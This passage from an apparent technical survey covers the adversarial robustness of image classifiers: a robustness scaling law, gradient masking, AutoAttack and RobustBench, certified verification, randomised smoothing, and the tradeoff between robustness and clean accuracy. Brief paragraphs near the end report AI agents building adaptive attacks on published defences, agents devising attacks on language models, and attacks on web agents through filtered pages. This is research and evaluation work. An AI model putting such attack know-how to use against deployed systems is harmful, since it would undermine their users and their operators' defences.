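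MeanSparse still ranked first among the 98 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed in July 2026. The newest of those models dates from 2024, perhaps because progress has slowed or because researchers have stopped submitting models. The list therefore cannot include anything that AI research agents have found since. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on 140 machine-learning research tasks, including robust training, and found them far from reliably beating methods designed by people. However, the models it tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, have since been replaced by stronger ones.

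### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how far more data and larger networks could take the existing method. They fitted a formula for the loss L on attacked test images. With their constants, it is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16},$$

where N is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of training images and F is their FID. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third is a floor that depends only on image quality. Poorer images raise this floor and slightly lower the second term, so extra data can remove less of the loss.

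To fit the formula, they trained eight networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images, showing each image about once. They first fitted the five constants that don't involve image quality, using 40 runs on their best images, which had an FID of 1.65. They then fitted the two quality exponents on three other sets of images. The formula predicted the loss on two sets left out of the fit.

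A straight line converts the loss into accuracy under a 40-step attack:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L.$$

With perfect images (F = 0) and unlimited N and D, the predicted loss is 0.48 and the predicted accuracy plateau is 89.8%. With images of the quality actually used, the loss floor rises to 0.56 and the accuracy plateau drops to about 84%.

Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, partly because each adversarial update takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which their small rating study put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect data. That would take 25,000 H100 chips about 3,000 years. Their record model used a little over 10²¹ operations. The published constants give about 89% at 10³⁰ operations, so the estimate shows where the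 curve becomes nearly flat, not exactly where it reaches human performance.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest run in the 40-run fit took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, so the estimate extends the curve by more than nine orders of magnitude. It assumes that the same powers of N and D apply over that whole range.

The estimate also assumes images better than any in the experiments. Lowering the FID from 1.65 to zero raises the plateau by six points, an increase that depends on the form Bartoldson and colleagues chose for the quality terms. They also fitted a more complex formula that handled their worst images better. Its floor for perfect images is 0.52, which the same line converts to 87%.

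The line relating loss to accuracy is another weak point. According to the formula, the largest run in the fit had a loss of about 0.73, far above the 0.48 at the plateau. The line also gives accuracies above 100% at losses below 0.34, so it must fail at low enough losses.

The constants describe one family of networks trained with one method, and a better method could change them. MeanSparse added 1.6 points without changing N, D or F. Bartoldson and colleagues note that an earlier group had gained 0.4 points over Wang and colleagues by modifying the network's architecture, and they conclude that progress requires more efficient algorithms and better architectures, not just more compute.

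Robust accuracy will probably plateau below 100% because perturbations of this size can change an image's correct label, but the height of the plateau is much less certain. The prediction that more compute will bring slow gains is more certain because it requires less extrapolation. With images of current quality, the formula predicts about 80% robust accuracy at 10²⁵ operations, roughly 7,000 times the compute used for the 73.71% model.

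### Dividing a fixed budget

The formula is most useful near the range in which Bartoldson and colleagues fitted it. Because the exponents of N and D are almost equal, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate as each other when compute increases. This balance may not apply to other kinds of robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares 36 vision models under black-box attacks such as visible masks and image corruptions. A tenfold increase in training data lowered the attacks' success rate by about 3 points, while a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by about 13 points.

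The formula can help a trainer balance model size against the number of training images. For example, the 2023 record model of Wang and colleagues had 267 million weights and trained for 2,000 epochs of 50,000 images, or 100 million images in all, which took about 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations. Bartoldson and colleagues calculated that a network with 79 million weights would make the best use of this compute. With the same compute, it can train on about 338 million images. The table applies the formula to both models with an FID of 1.65.

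| | Earlier record | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 267 million | 79 million |
| Training images | 100 million | 338 million |
| Loss due to network size | 0.064 | 0.085 |
| Loss due to limited data | 0.109 | 0.082 |
| Floor | 0.561 | 0.561 |
| Predicted accuracy | 70.8% | 71.2% |
| Measured accuracy under AutoAttack | 70.69% | 71.59% |

The smaller network loses 0.021 because of its size but gains 0.027 from the additional data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained this network, and it scored 0.9 points higher than the earlier record. The difference is probably not due to chance, since five runs of a smaller network by Wang and colleagues varied by only about 0.12 points. But the formula predicts a gain of only 0.4 points, so some of the improvement may come from other changes, such as better images and retuned training settings.

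Someone who expects to use the model heavily can train an even smaller one. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that halving the network from its best size and adding enough data to compensate increases training computation by only about 10% and roughly halves the computation per prediction.

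## Measuring robustness inside the set

Most robust accuracies quoted so far were measured by attacking the model. An attack can miss an adversarial example that exists, so *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes accuracy under attack as an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and proven accuracy as a lower bound.

The upper and lower bounds can be far apart. For the CIFAR-10 network that Zhang, Wang and colleagues searched systematically, they are 20.8% and 9.0%.

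### How gradient masking misleads

An attack can also fail because the model's gradients are useless to it. Suppose a model with one input rounds x to the nearest multiple of 0.1 and then computes the score 1 − 4x. The clean input is x = 0, with label +1 and ε = 0.3. The model makes an error at x = 0.3, where the score is −0.2. But the score falls in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD stays where it starts. It finds an error only if its random start lands above 0.25, which happens one time in twelve. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when computing the gradient, which is then −4, and go straight to 0.3, so the rounding makes the model harder to attack with PGD but no more robust.

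Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence's design can cause gradient masking:

- A step such as rounding has no useful derivative, or numerical errors make the gradient wrong.
- The model randomises itself or its input, so a single gradient reflects only one random draw.
- The model repeats a computation many times before answering, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control on the way back.

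"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defense can deprive an attack of useful gradients, and a way around each. If a step in the defense has no useful gradient, the attack substitutes a smooth approximation of that step when computing gradients. If the defense is randomized, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws. If the gradients vanish or explode, the attack uses a change of variables. The paper also lists five warning signs that a defense has this problem.

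| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a multi-step attack | The multi-step attack has probably become stuck |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | The white-box attacker knows strictly more |
| An attack with no limit on the perturbation leaves some accuracy | The attacker could replace the image with one from another class |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | Gradients should make the search easier |
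| A much larger radius does not make the attack more successful | The larger ball contains the smaller one |

Masking can arise unintentionally. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of voting and adversarial machine learning, reports that one multi-step attack left a small network with 16% accuracy even when every pixel could take any value, although accuracy was expected to fall to zero. The researchers concluded that the cross-entropy loss was masking the gradients and refined their attack.

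A model that shows none of the five signs may still have masked gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the signs as a sufficient test, although the signs do not cover every case. Athalye and colleagues had given the same warning in 2018.

### Defences that failed and one that held

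Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of them relied on masked gradients. New attacks cut the accuracy of six of these to between 0% and 9%, and the seventh's, on MNIST, to 55%.

The two defences that did not rely on masking both used adversarial training. The network of Madry et al. kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031, and Athalye and colleagues found no evidence against its published claims. The other defence, a variant that trains partly on attacks against an earlier model, kept 15% accuracy at about half that radius.

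Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. The share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020, but this did not solve the problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one, in most cases to that of an undefended model.

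The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones they replaced. The original evaluations had often reused an attack that broke some earlier defence without adapting it to the new one, or had added complications that made the attack weaker. Some used a loss whose maximum was not an adversarial example, so even a perfect search would have failed.

Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, although the papers proposing them had claimed that the combination made their defence stronger. If the added defence weakens the training attack, the model trains on easier inputs and does not learn to resist harder ones.

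*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as "empirically robust", but notes that it scales poorly with model size and reduces clean accuracy. However, adversarial training has shown one of the warning signs, since the gradient-free Square Attack beat the gradient attacks on the MNIST network of Madry et al.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

Designing a new attack for every model takes expertise and time. Croce and Hein created AutoAttack as a minimum test that anyone can run without choosing settings. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that have survived so far:

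1. An improved PGD attack climbs the cross-entropy loss for 100 steps and adjusts its own step size. This protects against a badly chosen step.
2. The same search uses a different loss and targets each of nine wrong classes in turn. It works on many models where cross-entropy gives a vanishing gradient.
3. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, instead of the highest loss within the ball. It works on some models with masked gradients.
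4. Square Attack makes up to 5,000 queries with random changes to square patches. It can succeed where gradients are useless.

The loss in the second attack is the difference of logits ratio (DLR). With the model's scores z in decreasing order as z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ and so on, its basic form is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

If the correct class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 doesn't change the model's answers or this loss, but the cross-entropy gradient would round to zero in floating-point arithmetic.

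The following CIFAR-10 results show why the test needs several attacks. Each figure is the accuracy that remained.

| Defence | Cross-entropy | DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with early stopping | 57.0% | 53.4% | 53.8% | 61.4% | 53.4% | 58% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% | 58.6% |
| A replacement for the softmax cross-entropy loss | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
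| k-Winners-Take-All | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

On the first network, all four attacks roughly agree. On the third, the cross-entropy attack alone would have given a robust accuracy of nearly 90% for a model that has none. K-Winners-Take-All is designed to destroy the gradient by keeping only the largest values in each layer. FAB found no adversarial examples for it, leaving its accuracy at 79.3%, the same as on unmodified images. Only Square Attack came close to the combined result.

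Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Accuracy under attack was lower than published for all but one of the 49 deterministic models. It was more than 10 points lower for thirteen of them, and more than 30 points lower for eight of those thirteen. The exception differed from its published figure by 0.03 points, and the researchers who proposed it had already tested it with 180 restarts of a 200-step attack. Accuracy was also lower than published for all nine randomised models, by more than 10 points for seven.

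Standard adversarial training lost much less robust accuracy. For example, Carmon and colleagues had measured 62.5% with PGD, and AutoAttack lowered this to 59.5%, which is the figure to compare with later AutoAttack records.

### RobustBench's rules and the case for adaptive attacks

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test, so it accepts only models on which such a fixed test is likely to work. An eligible classifier must meet three conditions:

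- Its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero.
- It gives the same output every time for the same input.
- It does not run an optimisation procedure while classifying.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences outside these limits, unless supported by a proof, mostly make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. The rules do exclude some legitimate methods, such as certified randomised defences. Contributors must also describe the model in a public paper and share its weights, so that the maintainers can repeat the test. Entries without weights can appear temporarily, marked as unverified.

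AutoAttack prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond what the gradient attacks achieve. The rule came from tests of the k-Winners-Take-All defense, where running Square Attack 30 times instead of once reduced accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%.

The leaderboard ranks models by the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each, which it lists beside the AutoAttack accuracy. The two figures differ by more than one percentage point for only four of its 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. That supports AutoAttack as a test of ordinary adversarially trained networks, though many of the models may never have been tested with a serious adaptive attack.

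Researchers who choose designs by their AutoAttack scores will sometimes select one that happens to defeat AutoAttack. Any fixed test has this weakness, and better attacks cannot remove it. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences they studied. RobustBench treats fixed and adaptive tests as complementary.

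Accuracy is still much lower when attackers know the defence. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple filters that process a web-shop page before an AI agent reads it. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against attackers who did not know about the filter and 8.3% against attackers who did. With added noise, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%. The samples were small, but the two 95% intervals for each filter do not overlap.

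### The MeanSparse record

MeanSparse, the modification that produced the highest AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10, loses its advantage under an adaptive attack. The attack uses a smooth approximation of MeanSparse's zero-gradient step and lowers the modified network's accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%. The original network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, scores 73.71%, and RobustBench now ranks it first.

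The same happened to an earlier network with the same modification. MeanSparse appeared to raise that network's accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the adaptive attack reduced it to 68.94%. These figures are all upper estimates, so they don't prove that the modification makes a network less robust, but they do remove the evidence that it helps. RobustBench had not marked either result as potentially unreliable, because Square Attack did no better than the gradient attacks. The ImageNet gain reported for MeanSparse is equally doubtful until someone tests it with an adaptive attack.

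### Newer attacks and automated testing

AutoAttack is no longer the strongest general test. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) presents an attack that succeeded more often than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 models, using about 1/38 as many forward passes and 1/16 as many backward passes.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, criticise the practice of testing at one radius. They estimate the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image, which gives the robust accuracy at every radius at once:

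$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\text{share of images whose smallest successful perturbation is larger than }\varepsilon.$$

If the smallest successful perturbations for five images are 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 levels out of 255, robust accuracy is 80% at 2/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 10/255. The model misclassifies the first image even without a perturbation.

The curves of two models can cross, so their ranking may depend on the radius. When Scionis and colleagues moved away from RobustBench's ℓ2 radius on CIFAR-10, 17 defences changed rank by at least five places. On ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places under ℓ∞. They also built combinations of attacks for different computing budgets and tested them on 13 defences not used to choose the combinations. Judged over the whole curve, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on up to 10 of the 13 defences for ℓ∞, and on 12 for ℓ2 even with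 the smallest budget. This comparison puts AutoAttack at some disadvantage because it was designed for a single radius.

AI agents can now do part of the adaptive work. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, gave agents the code of published defences and asked them to produce adversarial images. They counted a defence as broken if its accuracy on those images fell below half its clean accuracy. The benchmark has 51 implementations from research projects and 24 rewritten as exercises for a course.

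In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the agents together broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real implementations. The best single model mentioned, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the real ones, compared with 13% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In an earlier round, the main obstacle was research code. The best agent got 31 of the 51 implementations to run in the required form and made 22 differentiable, but successfully attacked only 11.

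Much stronger models have appeared since, so these rates probably understate what agents can do now. In a related area, *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents invented attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. If agents become reliable at this, researchers could use them to run adaptive attacks on a new defence before publishing it. Even if an agent's attack failed, the measured robustness would still be only an upper estimate.

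### Proof with interval bounds

Because the trainer specifies the perturbation set, an evaluator can try to prove that no perturbation in it changes the network's prediction. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, replaces each input value with the range the attacker can choose from, then computes a range for every later value in the network.

Take a network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad \text{score}=h_1-h_2.$$

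A positive score is correct, and the input is (0.6, 0.3), which scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of x₁ | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Range of x₂ | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Range of h₁ | 0.7 to 1.1 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| Range of h₂ | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.7 |
| Interval bound on the score | 0.2 to 1.0 | −0.2 to 1.3 |
| True lowest score | 0.4 | 0.2 |

At ε = 0.1 the lower bound is positive, which proves that the attacker cannot succeed. At ε = 0.2 the bound is −0.2, so interval arithmetic is inconclusive, although the network is safe. The bound is too low because the calculation combines the lowest h₁, which needs a low x₁, with the highest h₂, which needs a high x₁, and the attacker cannot choose both at once. For this input, interval arithmetic can prove safety only at radii below 0.15, while the network is safe at any radius below 0.3.

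In a deep network, these errors accumulate from layer to layer. If the network was trained normally or with PGD, the final ranges are usually too wide to prove anything at the standard radii.

### Training for a proof

The remedy is to train the network so that its bounds stay tight. For each image, the trainer computes the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class, then applies the cross-entropy to these pessimistic scores. The resulting loss is never smaller than the true worst case, whereas PGD gives a loss that is never larger:

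$$L_{\text{PGD}}\ \le\ \max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\ \le\ L_{\text{bound}}.$$

In the small network at ε = 0.2, PGD finds the true worst score of 0.2, which gives a logistic loss of 0.598. The interval bound of −0.2 gives 0.798. Training on the bound loss lowers a guaranteed upper limit on the loss for every perturbation in the set, and it takes only about twice the computation of an ordinary update. But it penalizes errors in the bound as well as real weaknesses in the network. Smaller weights and simpler features can reduce those errors, but they also lower accuracy. Practitioners usually start with a tiny radius and raise it gradually, because the bounds are too loose at first to be informative.

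Hybrid methods take a position between the two losses. The most direct one uses a weighted average,

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{PGD}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{bound}},$$

which equals 0.648 in the example when α is 0.25. Another finds an adversarial example and computes interval bounds only for a small box around it. Both give up some ease of proof for better accuracy, and both need a more precise method to verify the finished network.

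### Complete verifiers

A complete verifier always reaches the right answer if it has enough time. The mixed-integer search of Tjeng and colleagues, described earlier, is one. Most current verifiers use branch and bound:

1. Compute bounds on the score over the whole set.
2. If they don't settle the question, choose a ReLU that could be on or off and treat the two cases separately.
3. Compute tighter bounds in each case, and keep splitting until every case is safe or one contains an adversarial example.

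In the small network at ε = 0.2, only h₂ can switch between on and off. When it is on, the score equals 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. When it is off, x₂ is at least as large as x₁, and the score x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.8. Splitting on h₂ therefore proves that the score is always positive, which interval arithmetic could not prove.

The number of cases can double with each split, so a verifier often runs out of time on a large network. When careful evaluators report certified accuracy, they count images the verifier leaves undecided as failures.

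### Randomised smoothing

For ℓ2 balls, randomised smoothing avoids analysing the inside of the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave it its standard form in 2019. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common answer. If a copy receives that answer with probability at least p, and p is above one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

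$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result. Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. The guarantee holds because a small shift of the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can alter the probabilities of the answers only a little.

With σ = 0.25, a probability of 90% gives a radius of 0.32. The usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5 requires about 97.7%. The true probability is unknown, so the method estimates a lower limit from samples. Even if all 1,000 noisy copies receive the same answer, the limit at 99.9% confidence is 99.3%, which gives a radius of 0.62. If all 100,000 do, the radius is 0.95. More noise allows larger radii but hides details that the classifier needs.

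An ℓ2 guarantee also implies an ℓ∞ guarantee, but a weak one in high dimensions. Covering the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, which can't be certified at this noise level even with 100,000 copies. The ball of radius 2/255 requires 0.43. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that the certified radii are typically smaller than imperceptible perturbations and that the computation is substantial.

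Sampling alone does not always give a certificate. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) start from a theorem. If a network enlarges distances near an image by at most a factor L, and the final classifier tolerates changes of size r in the network's output, then the whole model tolerates changes of size r/L in the image. But they enforce the limit L only at randomly sampled points during training, and an unsampled point could violate it, so they describe the model's robustness as empirical. Smoothing needs only a probability, which samples can estimate with a known confidence, whereas L is a maximum over every point.

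### Certified and empirical accuracy compared

The table compares certified CIFAR-10 results for ℓ∞ perturbations with results under AutoAttack. The hybrid results come from De Palma and colleagues' *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023). The 2020 network comes from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, and RobustBench lists both certified and AutoAttack results for it.

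| Radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Hybrid training | About 80% | About 63% | At least the certified figure |
| 2/255 | PGD training, from Redgrave and Czajka | 83.9% | Unknown | 76.0% |
| 8/255 | Hybrid training | About 53% | About 35% | At least the certified figure |
| 8/255 | Bound-based training, 2020 | 44.73% | 32.24% | 32.64% |
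| 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | Unknown | 73.71% |

The gap at 8/255 is about 40 points, and loose proofs explain little of it. The 2020 network's certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack differ by only 0.4 points, so its true robust accuracy is known to within that margin. On MNIST at 0.3, a network trained for certification has a certified accuracy of 93.32% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 93.96%. That network also had the highest accuracy under attack of any MNIST model in Croce and Hein's study.

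Most of the gap on CIFAR-10 comes from the networks themselves. Training for tight bounds restricts what a network can learn, and this matters more at a larger radius and on images that are harder to classify than handwritten digits. Verification also works better on small networks, while the best results under attack come from very large ones. The network by Bartoldson and colleagues is currently too large for anyone to verify at 8/255. Its true robust accuracy is probably close to 73.71%, because stronger attacks have only slightly lowered the accuracy of similar networks, but no proof rules out a much lower figure.

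### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies to one input, one perturbation set and one fixed model. It proves that the model gives the same answer for every permitted change to that input. A certified accuracy of 63% means that the model's answer is correct and has such a proof for 63% of the test images. This figure does not identify which new images will be safe. The user can run the verifier on a new image, but without a label the proof shows only that the answer is stable, and it could still be wrong.

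The proof also assumes that the correct label stays the same throughout the set. It does not cover changes outside the set, and retraining the model invalidates it. A certificate from randomised smoothing applies to the majority vote over noisy copies of the image, not to the underlying network, and has a small chance of being wrong, often set at 0.1% per image.

### A checklist for judging a robustness claim

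1. Identify the norm, the radius, the pixel scale and the attacker's knowledge. A figure for 2/255 or for a black-box attacker is not comparable with one for a white-box attacker at 8/255.
2. Check how many images the test used. With 1,000 images and an accuracy near 50%, sampling error alone is about three points either way.
3. Look for rounding, randomness, repeated computation or filtering of the input. If the model has any of these, an AutoAttack score is not enough.
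4. Find the accuracy under each attack separately. Be suspicious if Square Attack beats the gradient attacks, or if cross-entropy and DLR give very different results.
5. Raise the radius until accuracy reaches zero. If it levels off above zero, fix the attack before believing any other figure.
6. Compare the defence with plain adversarial training on the same network and data. If it modifies an existing robust model, run the adaptive attack on both versions.
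7. Ask who designed the adaptive attack and whether it targets the part of the model that supposedly provides the robustness. Give more weight to attempts by outsiders with access to the weights.
8. Request accuracies at several radii, especially when two models are close.
9. For a certified figure, check that the proof covers the deployed model and the stated set, that undecided images count as failures, and what confidence level applies if the method uses sampling.

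## Counting the cost in accuracy on unmodified inputs

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on unmodified inputs. Papers on robust models report this clean accuracy, but they rarely give the accuracy of the same network after ordinary training, so readers cannot tell how much accuracy was lost. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* estimates the loss for 186 RobustBench models by comparing each with an ordinarily trained network of the same or a related architecture, and with the best ordinary model on the dataset. The table shows the average gaps in percentage points.

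| Dataset and perturbation set | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to matched network | Exact matches only | Gap to best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

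Of the 184 matches that Bunzel found, 90 are exact and 94 are approximations. The approximations probably inflate the CIFAR-100 figure. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has a clean accuracy of 75.13% and a reported gap of 20.21 points, which implies that its ordinary counterpart scores 95.34%. But that is the counterpart's accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a similar network scores only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The 14.0-point gap from the ten exact CIFAR-100 matches is therefore more trustworthy. Some of the paper's figure captions also contradict its tables, including one that puts every CIFAR-10 model below 64% clean accuracy.

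Other choices make the loss in accuracy look smaller than it is. The ordinary ImageNet accuracies come from an older training recipe, although better recipes exist. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ group used extra training data, which the matched ordinary networks generally did not have. Anyone planning to deploy a robust model can avoid these problems by training the same network on the same data without attacks and comparing the two models' accuracy on unmodified inputs.

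If an ordinary network has 96% accuracy, a loss of 7.6 points raises its errors from 4 per 100 images to nearly 12. Under the break-even rule from the discussion of threat models, attackers would have to supply about 12% of all inputs before the average CIFAR-10 model in the ℓ∞ group made fewer errors than an ordinary one. On ImageNet, the share is about 15%. Both break-even shares assume that the ordinary model fails on every attacked input.

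### A task in which the cost is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one reliable feature and d weak ones:

- The reliable feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each weak feature comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

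Suppose the reliable feature matches the label with probability p = 0.95, and each of the d = 10,000 weak features has a mean of η = 0.03 in the direction of the label. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 does so 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore favours the weak features. An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature to 0.03 in the opposite direction, and the average then matches the label's sign only 0.1% of the time. The same attacker cannot change the sign of the reliable feature, because its original value is always +1 or −1.

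Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's clean error is at most δ and ε is at least 2η, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 19 × 0.01, or 19%. This follows from a counting argument. The reliable feature is wrong for 5% of inputs, and a classifier with 1% error can misclassify at most a fifth of these. To classify the rest correctly, it must follow the weak features instead of the reliable one.

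The attacker takes an input whose reliable feature is right and shifts its weak features to match the other class. The result looks exactly like an input from the other class whose reliable feature is wrong, so the classifier chooses the other class at least four times in five. It stays correct on at most a fifth of the 95% of inputs whose reliable feature is right, which is 19% of all inputs. It could get some of the remaining 5% right under attack only by making more errors on unmodified inputs than its accuracy on them allows.

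A classifier that uses only the reliable feature scores 95% with or without an attacker. It loses four points of clean accuracy and gains at least 76 points under attack. More training data would not remove this tradeoff, because it exists even when the distribution is fully known.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attacker does not produce proper adversarial examples. In the example above, an input with shifted weak features is far more likely to belong to the other class, even if its reliable feature still indicates the original one. If the correct label is the more likely class, then the label has changed, so the classifier is right to change its answer. The example describes real images only if they contain features that predict the label well but that people ignore when deciding what a picture shows.

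### Robust and non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for such features in photographs. They define a feature as any number computed from the image. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still correlates with it after the attacker makes the worst permitted change. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

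In one experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features from the CIFAR-10 training set:

1. Train a network adversarially.
2. For each training image, start from a randomly chosen other image and adjust its pixels until the network's last internal layer responds to it almost as it does to the training image.
3. Give the adjusted image the label of the training image.
4. Train a new network on the adjusted images in the ordinary way, without attacks.

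Features that the robust network ignores should then carry no information about the label, because they come from an unrelated picture. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in step 1. They tested every network on the original test images, with attacks bounded in ℓ2 norm.

| Training images | Training | Clean | ℓ2 radius 0.25 | ℓ2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
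| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Adjusted to match a robust network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adjusted to match an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the filtered images gave considerable robustness, though much less than adversarial training did. The fragility of ordinary networks therefore depends partly on the data, not only on the training method.

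In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues kept only the non-robust features. They gave each image a small perturbation that made an ordinary network classify it as a chosen wrong class, then relabelled the image as that class. The whole training set looked mislabelled to a person. Yet when the wrong classes were picked at random, a new network trained on this set classified 63.3% of the original test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

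In a stricter version, every image was given the label of the next class on the list. A network that learned these labels from the features people see would misclassify the test set, but the trained network still reached 43.7% accuracy. The perturbations must have contained patterns that help classify ordinary photographs.

The same idea could explain why adversarial perturbations transfer between networks. Networks trained separately on similar data learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that exploits them in one network often works on another. Ilyas and colleagues found that the architectures that learned most from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by attacks built on the original network.

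Non-robust features do not account for every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for those that exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights instead of features of the data. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran's published response to their paper constructs adversarial examples that do not exploit non-robust features.

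Adversarial training keeps the network from using non-robust features that would help it classify unmodified images, which is why accuracy on those images can fall. With enough data, a network might still reach the same accuracy using robust features alone.

### Whether real classes are far enough apart

In the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, accuracy and robustness conflict only if the two classes overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues checked whether real image classes overlap in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. The upper limit on the radius described earlier is half the smallest such distance.

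| Dataset | Attack radius in the study | Half the smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet (groups of similar classes) | 0.005 | 0.090 |

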